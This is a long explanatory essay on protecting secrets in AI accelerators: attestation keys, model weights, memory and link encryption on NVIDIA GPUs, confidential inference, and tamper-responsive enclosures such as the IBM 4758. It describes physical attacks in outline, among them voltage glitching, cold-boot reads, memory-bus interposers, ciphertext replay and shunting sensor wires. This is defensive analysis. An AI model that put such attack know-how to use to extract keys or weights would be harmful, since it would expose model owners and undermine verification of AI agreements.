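# Assuming that anything extractable from an AI chip outside its secure operating envelope is exposed

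## What the assumption says and where an AI chip keeps its secrets

Under the exposure assumption, some designers of secure hardware treat anything an attacker could read from a chip outside its operating envelope as already known to the attacker. The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the chip's physical defences work, with the enclosure intact, the power on, the voltage, temperature and clock in range, and the sensors running.

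AI accelerators are the chips that train and run large AI models. NVIDIA, an American company, designed most of those in use. An accelerator holds cryptographic keys that it uses to prove its identity, and someone who copies them may be able to pass off another machine as the chip. While training or running a model, the accelerator also holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.

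The rule is for planning, not for making predictions about particular thieves. Cryptographers have long used a milder rule, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, of designing a system as if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Under the exposure assumption, the key is treated as known too, unless the chip's defences were running and withstood the attack.

### The operating envelope

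The word "envelope" covers a place, a range of physical conditions and a stretch of time, and it helps to keep them apart.

In the spatial sense, the envelope is whatever lies inside the physical barrier. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (a proposal to build checks on use into accelerators), describe barriers around one chip, one circuit board, a tray of accelerators, a rack or, in the extreme case, a whole data centre. If the barrier stops at the chip, an attacker can reach every wire that leaves it, so the chip has to encrypt what it sends. A barrier around a rack lets the wires inside carry plain data, but an attacker who gets through it reaches many accelerators at once. The larger barrier also encloses more parts that may fail, and somebody has to open it to replace them.

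A chip computes correctly only within a certain range of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Outside that range it makes errors, some of which are useful to an attacker. Petrie and Aarne describe the common case, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the supply voltage while the chip checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. A chip without countermeasures can then accept a false signature. A speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns* explains that chilled memory can hold its contents after power-off for long enough that someone can read them. Chips designed to resist these attacks therefore carry sensors for voltage, laser light, radiation, temperature and the rate of temperature change.

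The envelope also has a limit in time, because sensors and the circuits that react to them work only while they have power. A chip on a warehouse shelf, in a lorry or in a pile of retired servers has no working defences unless a battery powers them. Without one, the chip is outside the envelope even if its enclosure is intact and the room is at 20 degrees.

### Two uses of "zero trust"

Designers who reason this way sometimes call their approach "zero trust". The phrase has an older and much better-known use in network security, where it means that a network authenticates every request and gives a machine no privileges for being inside the office. Dixon, in *A Zero Trust Approach to Architecting Silicon*, traces that use to the research firm Forrester in 2010. Dixon, an Intel fellow, wants to extend the approach to hardware, where designers usually assume that a message on an internal connection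 came from the right component. Dixon proposes that components authenticate one another, down to the separate pieces of silicon in one package. Others use the phrase even more loosely. Leef (2022), for example, gave a talk on automating security features in chip design tools at a workshop on "Zero Trust Hardware Architectures".

All of this concerns who may request data, while the exposure assumption concerns what an attacker can find without making a request. A chip could authenticate every message it receives and still store its identity key in a form that a laboratory can read off the silicon. One of Dixon's principles, that a system which fails should leave no secrets behind, comes close to the exposure assumption. Dixon's example is the cold-boot attack, which exploits secrets that remain in memory after a restart.

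Zero trust, as used here, is a design stance, so there is no test that certifies a chip as zero trust. FIPS 140, by contrast, is a certification scheme that covers the tamper defences of cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne found four devices from two vendors on sale at its highest level.

### How encrypted weights reach a chip

The secrets on an accelerator depend on one another. Suppose a developer rents accelerators in somebody else's data centre and wants to run a model there without letting the operator copy it. The developer encrypts the weights under a new key, called the data key. The encrypted file can then be safely sent over any network and stored on any disk, but the developer still has to get the data key to the right machine and no other.

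The machine needs somewhere to use that key out of the operator's sight. That place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates even from the people who run the computer. In a TEE, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the hardware encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, detects tampering with that memory, and produces a signed statement of what software it loaded. NVIDIA's TEE consists of the accelerator, or GPU, and a confidential virtual machine, which is an isolated virtual computer on the server's ordinary processor.

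Before releasing the data key, the developer asks for the signed statement, which engineers call an attestation. NVIDIA publishes few details of how its version works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents, driver code and experiments on the H100, an NVIDIA accelerator of the Hopper generation. It goes roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses on the chip, one-time switches that nobody can reset. This serves as the root key, the secret from which the device derives others.
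2. At start-up the GPU combines the fused secret with measurements of its firmware. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The result is the attestation key.
3. With the attestation key the GPU signs a report containing 64 records of measurements.
4. The developer's software follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's own root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
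5. It then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

The comparison is quite literal. NVIDIA repaired some Hopper GPUs by using fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels, which changed the measurements. The company had to issue an advisory explaining that any resulting attestation failures were not a security vulnerability.

If everything matches, the developer concludes that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running known firmware. The signature itself proves only that whoever holds a genuine attestation key signed a correct list of measurements. The developer's conclusion follows only if the key has stayed inside the chip.

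The developer can now send the data key wrapped, meaning encrypted under another key, so that only a holder of the second key can recover the first. Petrie and Aarne use wrapping in their protocol for linking accelerators. Each device makes a random session key, encrypts copies of it to the public keys of its approved partners, and sends them out. Wrapping also helps with storage, because a device can keep any number of wrapped keys in ordinary flash memory as long as it protects the one key that opens them. The drawback is that an attacker who gets that key can unwrap all the others. The linking protocol has a similar weakness, since each device uses a single session key for all its partners. An attacker who breaks into one partner can therefore read or forge whatever the device sends to any of them.

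In NVIDIA's system, the natural recipient of the data key is the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them to send to the GPU. To protect the transfer, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive further keys from it. On the H100, Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys: six for the processor that manages the GPU, six for its security processor and 32 for the engines that copy data. The GPU decrypts the weights into a protected region of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory inside the accelerator's package. The weights are stored there in plaintext because the GPU's arithmetic units work on unencrypted numbers.

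### Where each secret sits

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI chips, sorts attackers by what they can access: only the parts outside the chip, such as memory and data buses; structures on the chip itself; or the factory, where they can plant a hidden circuit. Whether a secret remains after the power is off matters just as much for the exposure assumption.

| Place | What it holds | After power-off |
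|---|---|---|
| Fuses on the accelerator | Root key; permanent settings, such as disabled memory channels | Stays for the life of the chip |
| Boot flash and similar memory on the board | Firmware; the setting that turns confidential computing on; in some proposals, wrapped keys and licences | Stays |
| Registers and fast on-chip memory (SRAM) | Working copies of derived and session keys; numbers in mid-calculation | Lost in normal conditions |
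| HBM in the accelerator's package | Weights, users' prompts and intermediate results, in plaintext on the H100 | Fades, more slowly in the cold |
| Host memory | The confidential virtual machine, encrypted; buffers with encrypted traffic and some plaintext control data | Fades, more slowly in the cold |
| Links between chips | Whatever is in transit | Nothing stays, though an eavesdropper may keep a recording |

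Protection for the bottom row has improved with each generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts traffic between processor and GPU but not NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that the later B200 encrypts the processor link, the command channel and NVLink, which reduces throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent in a well-configured system answering users' requests. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, the newest racks encrypt every bus.

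Whether HBM is encrypted is less clear. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the B100, a sibling of the B200, has encrypted HBM. Asad and Grunseid state in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they do not list HBM among the boundaries that the system encrypts, and they did not audit security. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for memory, which could mean encryption or only that the chip refuses outside requests to read it. Refusing requests would not stop an attacker who reads the memory with a probe. A designer who holds the exposure assumption would therefore have to treat HBM as plaintext until NVIDIA specifies otherwise.

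There is a reason for a manufacturer to hesitate here, and Petrie and Aarne give a rough calculation of it. They allow about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate one byte, and take the H100's capacity as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. The share of the chip's capacity that encryption would use is then

share = (bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

This comes to about 0.5 per cent for the link to the host processor, at 128 billion bytes per second, about 3 per cent for NVLink, at 900 billion, and about 11 per cent for HBM, at some 3 trillion. These figures are only good to an order of magnitude, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better, but the gap between the links and HBM may explain why the links were encrypted first.

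The storage in the top two rows causes the most trouble for the assumption, because it keeps its contents even when no defence is running. Yet proposals to check how people use AI chips depend on this kind of storage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists memory that survives a loss of power among the basic requirements, since the chip must keep its keys and licences from one day to the next. While an H100 is running, only its security processor can read the root key. Powered circuits enforce that restriction, so it does not stop someone from examining an unpowered chip under a microscope. If any laboratory can read the fuses that hold this key, a strict designer has to treat the root key as exposed from the first time the chip leaves guarded custody.

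### Why designers assume the worst

Attacks on a device can be grouped into layers by what they exploit. The top layer is user mistakes, such as weak passwords, followed by protocol errors and then software bugs. Attackers can exploit many of these remotely. The next layer is hardware logic errors, such as a test port left open. Below that are side channels. Even a chip with flawless logic can leak secrets through its timing, power draw or radio emissions. The bottom layer is direct readout, in which the attacker opens the chip and inspects the physical structures that store the bits.

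Better code and protocols do not protect a stored secret from direct readout. A designer can add to the attacker's work by making the structures that hold the secret smaller, burying them or scattering them, but the only real defence is for the device to erase the secret before the attacker can read it. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) call this zeroization and place it at the mild end of a range of responses to tampering that extends to permanent self-destruction.

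A chip can erase a secret during an intrusion only if something detects the intrusion and there is enough power and time to finish erasing. These are the same conditions that define the operating envelope. The exposure assumption rests entirely on the fact that nothing will erase the secret outside that envelope. The attacker therefore has no deadline, can use any instrument, and sets off no alarm. An attacker with several chips of the same type can also ruin a few while learning how to open the next.

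The 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* applies the argument to AI hardware. It assumes that an adversary with enough time to image or modify a chip can extract both stored secrets and those in use. The talk offers little evidence for this, since the speaker's experiments were about destroying GPUs and included no attempt to extract a key from one.

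A sensible objection is that designers should prepare for software attacks before direct readout, which is rare. Direct readout requires physical possession of the chip and its target is a few microns across, whereas software bugs are common and an attacker can use the same one on thousands of machines. NVIDIA's own threat model, the list of attacks that the product is meant to withstand, excludes opening the package to probe the internal wiring or the HBM. Gu and colleagues accept that exclusion, reasoning that modern packaging makes such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

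The strength of the objection depends on how hard readout has become, which is an empirical question. But the objection leaves out that a manufacturer can patch a bug after someone finds it, whereas a root key in fuses is fixed for the life of the chip while laboratory instruments keep improving. It therefore seems reasonable to hold permanent secrets to a stricter standard than code. At the least, the exposure assumption helps correct marketing claims. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide for AI developers, repeats one company's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access. That claim is hard to assess without knowing which attacker the company had in mind, how long the attacker had, and whether the power was on.

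### Two motives and four views

Designers of AI hardware worry about readout for two reasons, and they do not always call for the same defence.

One risk is theft of the weights. Reuel and colleagues expect models to become more tempting targets as they grow more capable. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service or an employee with site access, and one success is enough because the copying can't be undone. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single compromised device could expose the weights.

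The other is false claims about how chips are used. Suppose a company or state promises to keep its AI training within agreed limits, and its accelerators sign records to back the promise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses schemes of this kind, in which inspectors compare measurements of a chip's firmware with reference values. Here the suspect is the chips' owner, who employs the guards and can take an accelerator to a laboratory without breaking into anything. An owner who extracted an attestation key could sign records of work that never happened. According to Petrie and Aarne, escaping a restriction on use might mean modifying thousands or even millions of accelerators, whereas theft requires only one. They also distinguish a covert adversary, who cheats only when detection is unlikely, from an overt adversary, who does not mind if the tampering is discovered.

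Designers have drawn four different conclusions. One, which underlies most commercial confidential computing, is that the data centre should prevent physical attacks. Locks, guards and cameras keep attackers' instruments away, while the chip defends against hostile software and tapped cables. Another, which underlies the more ambitious versions of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is that secrets should exist only inside an intact, powered enclosure and be erased when someone breaches it.

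A third group prefers chips that hold no secret worth extracting. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that run only under licence. Each chip checks signatures but never makes them, so it needs only a public key, which an attacker can read without doing harm. Finally, some designers accept some extraction provided that the tampering is evident. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) offers them some support, since it rejects "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts adversaries into three tiers by capability.

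Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact: how hard it is to read secrets out of modern chips, how much an attacker can reach with one stolen key, and whether anyone can enforce an operating envelope in a working data centre, where the chips run hot and technicians need access to them.

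## The view that physical attack is the data centre's problem

Companies that sell confidential computing (running programs in TEEs) design it mainly to protect against hostile software and dishonest administrators. They leave protection against most physical attacks to the data centre operator. Someone who takes this view can accept the exposure assumption and still think it seldom matters, because an accelerator in a guarded rack stays inside its secure operating envelope until vetted staff remove it.

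### What the vendors promise

Intel restated its position in October 2025, after university researchers attacked its recent server processors with an interposer, a small board that sits between a processor and its memory module. Its notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, states that the work "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". AMD also places physical attacks on the memory bus outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, its TEE for virtual machines.

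NVIDIA promises slightly more. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) puts "basic" physical attacks in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope. Its example of a basic attack is an interposer on the memory bus or on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and a GPU. Engineers commonly use PCIe analysers to debug new chips, so the tools are easy to get. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gave the same two lists when the product was new. Both papers mention that security might seem to start with restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks, then discuss what the chip must add.

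NVIDIA aims to ensure that an interposer on the server's main memory leaks nothing, but according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the processor maker protects that memory. A customer who buys both NVIDIA's and Intel's products therefore has NVIDIA's assurance about a component that Intel makes and has declined to defend against interposers.

The defences against administrators are much more thorough. A server usually contains a small management computer that lets technicians log in remotely, update firmware and control the power. In confidential mode, the GPU gives that computer only basic health readings. The GPU also disables its debugging port and the performance counters that someone might use to infer what a program is doing.

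### Server memory encryption and the missing freshness

A server processor with a TEE has an encryption circuit between its caches and main memory. Data leaves the processor in lines, usually of 64 bytes. The circuit encrypts each line on the way out and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that software cannot read. Someone who taps the memory bus therefore sees only encrypted data (ciphertext).

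Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption for this. The ciphertext C of a line depends only on the key K, the line's address a and its contents P:

C = E(K, a, P).

Including the address in the encryption means that the same contents produce different ciphertext at different addresses. But if a program writes the same contents to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. If an address can hold only a few possible values, an observer may be able to compile a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value, as TEE.fail did.

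The scheme also lacks freshness, meaning proof that a value is the latest one written. An attacker who can write to the bus can record a line's ciphertext, wait for the program to change the line, and put the old ciphertext back. The processor decrypts it normally because it is a valid encryption for that address.

NVIDIA's engineers rejected deterministic encryption for the connection between processor and GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur call it "unacceptable" for repeated messages to produce repeated ciphertext, because an attacker could learn from the pattern. The connection uses AES-GCM, a standard method that combines each message with a new 96-bit number and adds an authentication tag. Both ends count the messages, so if an attacker replays an old one, the receiver's count no longer matches and the check fails.

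This takes little storage on a link, where messages arrive in order and one counter can serve a whole channel. A processor reads its memory in any order, so it would need a separate counter for every line. A terabyte of memory (2⁴⁰ bytes) has 2³⁴ lines, or about 17 billion. At eight bytes each, the counters would fill 128 gigabytes, far too much to keep on the processor. They would have to go into main memory, where an attacker could replay them along with the data.

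The usual remedy is a tree of counters. Each block of eight counters gets a counter of its own, eight of those form another block with its own counter, and so on up to a single block that stays on the processor. If every line also has an eight-byte authentication tag, the extra memory as a share of the data is

8/64 for counters + 8/64 for tags + 1/56 for the upper levels ≈ 27 per cent.

Reads get slower too. In the worst case, reading one line from a terabyte of memory means fetching eleven blocks of counters as well as the tag, although caching avoids most of this. Packing 64 short counters into each block cuts the worst case to five blocks, and the counters then take up less than 2 per cent of memory. But short counters overflow sooner, and when one does, the processor has to re-encrypt the whole group.

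Intel's first processors with SGX, its original TEE, had a counter tree that covered a protected region of only 128 megabytes. Intel dropped the tree when it extended SGX to servers with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

Leaving out the integrity tree was reasonable if the attacker is software. A hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, cannot put old data back into protected memory if the processor blocks its writes. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP over AMD's older SEV because it guards against such interference. The tree's absence helps only an attacker with equipment on the memory bus, and on this view the data centre's operator is responsible for keeping such people out.

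### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

NVIDIA considered memory inside the package safe from common tools such as interposers, so it left the H100's HBM unencrypted, which lets the GPU use that memory at full speed. Firewalls on the chip block outside reads of the protected region, and any engine that copies data out of the region must encrypt it first.

NVIDIA's loose wording may have contributed to the conflicting accounts of Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which seems to describe encrypted HBM. But Nertney used almost the same words in 2023 about the H100, whose HBM holds plaintext.

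In the release notes for its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with its memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts the data it sends to them. The entry for the B200, which has HBM inside the package, includes no such statement. The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA encrypts only the memory traffic that an interposer could reach. This is an inference from an omission, and NVIDIA could settle it by stating whether the B200 encrypts the data it sends to HBM.

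It is also unclear whether Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA promises to protect Rubin's memory but does not say that it will be encrypted. VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE (2026) describe encryption for data travelling between the GPUs and processors, which does not establish that data held in HBM is encrypted.

Speed is a weaker excuse for leaving HBM unencrypted than it used to be. By VentureBeat's figures, Rubin's HBM carries about 22 trillion bytes per second, roughly seven times the H100's rate, and an encryption circuit would have to keep up with that. But NVIDIA encrypts each Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic, which runs at 3.6 trillion bytes per second, more than the H100's HBM carried.

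### Links and whole racks

NVIDIA has made clearer progress on the links between GPUs. On Hopper, a customer can put eight GPUs into one confidential virtual machine, but NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from that mode to improve performance. Because all eight GPUs are assigned to the same customer, another customer's software can't access the NVLink traffic, but someone with a probe on the connection could still read it.

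Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software support came later. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA still limited each confidential virtual machine to one B200, but a user later reported in the thread that a system of eight B200s was working with full NVLink encryption. Vera Rubin extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

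Confidential computing slows AI workloads only modestly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares a large language model's speed with confidential computing on and off, using B300 GPUs, a later Blackwell product. The company tested seven levels of simultaneous use, each with short and long prompts. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, with an average loss of about 5 per cent for the short prompts and 3 per cent for the long ones. Only two of the fourteen settings reached the headline figure of 98 per cent of normal performance, so that figure is better than the typical result.

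Encryption also gives only partial protection against eavesdropping. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the body of commands sent to the GPU's management processor but not the data that organises the command queue. NVIDIA warns in the release notes that Hopper's eight-GPU mode cannot replace its encryption keys during a session. An attacker with physical access could therefore collect ciphertext and try to break it. The customer's remedy is to restart the virtual machine.

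### Releasing weights to an attested machine

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how a model's owner can run the model on a provider's hardware without revealing the weights. The design depends on a service that holds the decryption key for the weights and releases it only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) that passes attestation.

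The table below shows how the weights get from the owner to the GPU. The connection, proof and release steps come from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. The last two steps describe that design on NVIDIA's hardware with a TEE on the server processor.

| Step | What happens | What depends on the building |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The owner encrypts the weights and stores the file with the provider | Nothing at the provider's site, though the owner has to guard or destroy its own plaintext copy |
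| Connection | The TEE opens an encrypted channel to the key service, and the provider's programs relay the traffic | Nobody reads the channel's keys from the server's memory |
| Proof | The TEE sends a signed attestation containing a new public key and keeps the matching private key | Nobody has extracted the attestation key or reads the new private key |
| Release | The key service checks the attestation, then encrypts the data key to the new public key and sends it | Nothing in this step, but the service cannot tell who is standing beside the machine |
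| Decryption | The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the weights | Nobody has an interposer on the memory bus |
| Loading | The TEE encrypts the weights again for the GPU, which decrypts them into HBM | Nobody probes the HBM or, in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVLink |

The proof step, attestation, is the most awkward. The owner wanted it to avoid having to trust the provider, but it is sound only if the provider, or somebody else, has kept the hardware safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the provider must guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust, for instance by leaking its private key.

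The owner can put the key service in one of three places. An account with the same cloud provider is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account there can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching a chip. An owner with the skill to secure its own machine elsewhere can avoid this by running the service on that machine. The service can also run inside the TEE next to the model, so the key never leaves the TEE.

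Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as effectively requiring the service that holds the key to be inside the TEE at the two highest of its five security levels, which are meant for models whose theft would be dangerous. Oddly, this puts the key to the most sensitive models in a building that may belong to someone the owner does not trust. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service has to keep the key in the encrypted memory of a machine that stays on. The key would soon be lost from memory after a power cut, which is what a designer who assumes that anything extractable is exposed would want.

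Two other design choices make the owner less dependent on the data centre's physical security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a TEE needs to load the weights, and logging every use. A thief with a forged attestation would then have to request the key while the service was online, and the request would be logged. They also describe accelerators that receive the data key directly, so that the server processor only forwards ciphertext. An interposer on the server's memory would then capture neither the key nor the weights, although the accelerator's own memory and attestation key would still need protection.

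### The case for relying on the building

The best argument for this view is that it fits the attackers a cloud customer is most likely to face. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that a large data centre may contain millions of servers, all with remote management. An intruder who gets into the management network could reach many of them in an afternoon without being seen. Someone with an interposer has to get into the building, open a particular server, and either leave the device there or come back for it. Far fewer people can do that than can log in as an administrator, and a small group is quite easy to monitor with guards and cameras.

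Confidential computing is still worth having if it protects only against people with high-level access to the host, who outnumber those who can handle the hardware. A TEE that works as intended means the customer no longer has to trust everyone with that access, but they still have to trust the chip makers and the people who can handle the hardware.

The alternative would also have drawbacks for every customer. A full counter tree uses memory and slows reads. Encrypted HBM needs circuits that can keep up with the fastest memory on the market, and a physical barrier makes repairs harder. Many customers also struggle to use the protection they already have. VentureBeat cites a survey by IDC, a market research firm, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, in which 84 per cent of respondents reported difficulty validating attestations. Such a company would probably gain more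 from checking its attestations properly than from a better defence against probes.

This argument seems strong for an ordinary business that rents GPUs from a large cloud company. The provider has little reason to steal one customer's data and a lot to lose if caught. It can also hire guards to watch its own technicians.

### When the operator is the suspect

The argument works less well when the customer has reason to fear the operator itself, which is the situation vendors sell confidential computing for. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. It lists what the architecture does and does not protect, and physical attack appears in neither list. But the provider employs the guards and issues the badges, so a customer who does not trust the provider cannot trust the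 data centre's physical security either.

Newer products make this harder to ignore. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading AI models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. NVIDIA describes the infrastructure provider as outside the trusted boundary. That is a fair description of the software, since the developer operates and verifies the environment itself, but the server is still in the provider's building. NVIDIA also promotes the technology for models that run on a customer's own premises, where the customer may be the one most tempted to copy the weights.

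Someone who holds this view could reply that "the operator" is not one person. An honest company may have one dishonest engineer, and then its guards and that engineer are not on the same side. A company that wanted to cheat would usually be a covert adversary, because it would lose its customers if it were caught. Independent auditors can also help. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite an outside review of Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed to prevent access by its own operators. But they admit that outsiders find such restrictions difficult to verify, and restricting operators' logins does not prevent a physical attack with a probe.

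The reply also depends on the company being free to act in its own interest. An intelligence service that can compel the company to cooperate does not care much about the company's reputation. A state whose own data centres are under inspection already controls them, so it does not need to compel anyone.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of the RAND standard, the TEE used for the most dangerous models must itself include protections against physical attack, so a secure building is not a substitute. Intel falls short of this requirement because it excludes interposers, and NVIDIA promises protection only against basic physical attacks. A model owner who wanted to meet the standard in somebody else's data centre would need hardware that can resist attacks by the staff who maintain it.

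## The view that secrets should exist only inside an intact, powered enclosure

Hardware that can resist the staff who maintain it has been sold since the 1990s, though it mostly protects bank keys. Its designers conclude from the exposure assumption that the hardware must erase its keys if somebody breaches the enclosure, and also before its defences lose power.

*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, traces the idea back to naval codebooks, which were weighted so that a crew facing capture could sink them. The first security modules in banks, boxes that processed customers' PINs, similarly ran the power supply to the key memory through lid switches, so that opening the lid erased the keys. Later models added light and tilt sensors, but a maintenance engineer could disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products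 kept batteries and other serviceable parts outside a sealed core.

### The IBM 4758

The best-documented device of this kind is the IBM 4758, released in August 1997. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes it as a plug-in card for servers with a complete small computer inside the barrier. Because it ran whole programs there, it is a closer precedent for an AI accelerator than a device that only stores keys.

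IBM wrapped the electronics in several layers of flexible sheet, each carrying a grid of conductors. A circuit monitored the grids for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. The conductors were non-metallic, and IBM set the whole package in a compound that closely resembled them. An attacker cutting through the compound would have trouble finding the conductors, let alone bridging them. A thin cable left the package between folds of the sheet, because an ordinary connector would have needed a hole in it.

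The card stored its secrets in static memory, which normally loses its contents without power. A small battery powered this memory and the sensors while the server was off. When the sensors detected an intrusion, a circuit connected the memory's power line to ground. It also isolated the data and control lines, since current leaking in through them could have preserved the contents. The circuit worked without the processor, which an attacker might already have stopped.

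The protected memory was small, so programs could keep bulk data in ordinary flash, encrypted under a key in the protected memory. Erasing that one key made everything in the flash unreadable.

Cutting the power does not always erase static memory. According to Anderson, the contents can last for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Ionising radiation can also make the memory hold its data. The 4758 had sensors for low temperature and radiation, and erased its keys if it detected either. Memory that holds the same value for years also starts to take a permanent imprint of it. In one security module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90 per cent of the relevant bits reappeared at power-up. IBM's software avoided this by periodically inverting the stored bits.

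The keys also have to originate inside the envelope. As the last step of manufacture, each 4758 generated its own key pair inside the finished package and exported only the public key for certification. It could later generate a new pair, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then delete the old private key. An NVIDIA accelerator cannot replace the identity key in its fuses this way.

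Anderson and a group of students put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through the hardware. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, which let someone with access to the host computer make the card leak keys by sending it a series of commands. Their failure to break the hardware is good evidence that it could withstand a capable university laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the hardware could withstand intelligence services, which seldom publish their successes.

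Cruder barriers have failed. Some older designs embedded loops of sensing wire in epoxy, and an attacker could slowly wear the epoxy away, find the wires and connect shunts around them. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used acid etching and masking to expose a live chip in the Vasco Digipass 270, a battery-powered security device. According to Anderson, this showed that decent lab technique is enough to attack live circuits behind wires in epoxy.

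Erasing keys on suspicion can disable a device that nobody has attacked. A temperature sensor reacts the same way to a thief's freezer and an aircraft hold, which can get as cold as −40 °C, and Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that arrived dead. IBM designed a procedure for reviving erased cards but decided not to offer it. Without its secrets, a card cannot prove that nobody has modified it, and Smith and Weingart feared that a skilled attacker could reassemble an opened card well enough to fool trained analysts. Under the same policy, the owner of an AI accelerator would lose a very expensive chip to a false alarm.

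### What FIPS 140-3 Level 4 requires

The 4758 earned the first certificate at Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, according to Smith, Perez and colleagues in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. NIST, the US standards agency, set out the current version, FIPS 140-3, in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012).

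Utimaco (2021), a maker of security modules, summarises how the physical requirements rise from level to level. Level 1 requires only production-grade equipment, and Level 2 requires locks or tamper evidence. At Level 3, the device must detect and respond to the opening of covers and doors. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects and responds to tampering, so it should also respond if an attacker drills through the wall instead of opening the door.

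Level 4 also covers attacks that change the conditions inside the enclosure without breaching it. ISO/IEC distinguishes two ways of dealing with voltages and temperatures outside the normal range. Environmental failure protection uses features in the device to prevent such conditions from compromising its security. Environmental failure testing uses laboratory tests to provide reasonable assurance that they would not. *FIPS 140-3 Standard Explained*, a guide by the networking equipment maker Digi, lists active protection among the features of Level 4. The device must detect abnormal voltage or temperature and respond, and it must erase its keys immediately when it detects an attack.

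A device that erased its keys at every small disturbance would be useless, so IBM used two thresholds. Weingart (1999), in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security*, separates an operating range from a damage range. Leaving the operating range put the card into reset, where it stopped working but kept its keys. Entering the damage range counted as tampering. Together with Smith and Weingart's account, this gives the following rules:

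| Condition | Card stops or gives a warning | Card erases its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | Below the processor's operating level | Above the upper limit |
| Temperature | Above the operating limit | Above the storage limit, or below a preset cold limit |
| Battery | Low charge | Failure |
| Radiation | No such stage | A significant amount |

Low voltage gets the milder response because the supply voltage passes through the low range whenever someone switches the server off. Extra or missing clock pulses can also cause errors that an attacker can exploit, so IBM generated the internal clocks on the card itself, where they could not be controlled from outside.

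NIST warns that conforming to the standard is not enough to make a module secure. The rating is still informative, because Level 4 is a large step up from Level 3. Anderson recalls that experts could often break Level 3 devices easily, and that many of the better commercial products fell between the two levels. IBM has kept making Level 4 cards. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for the later IBM 4769, now has "historical" status, but only because the agency has retired FIPS 140-2, the version of the standard under which IBM obtained it.

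### The enclosure in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

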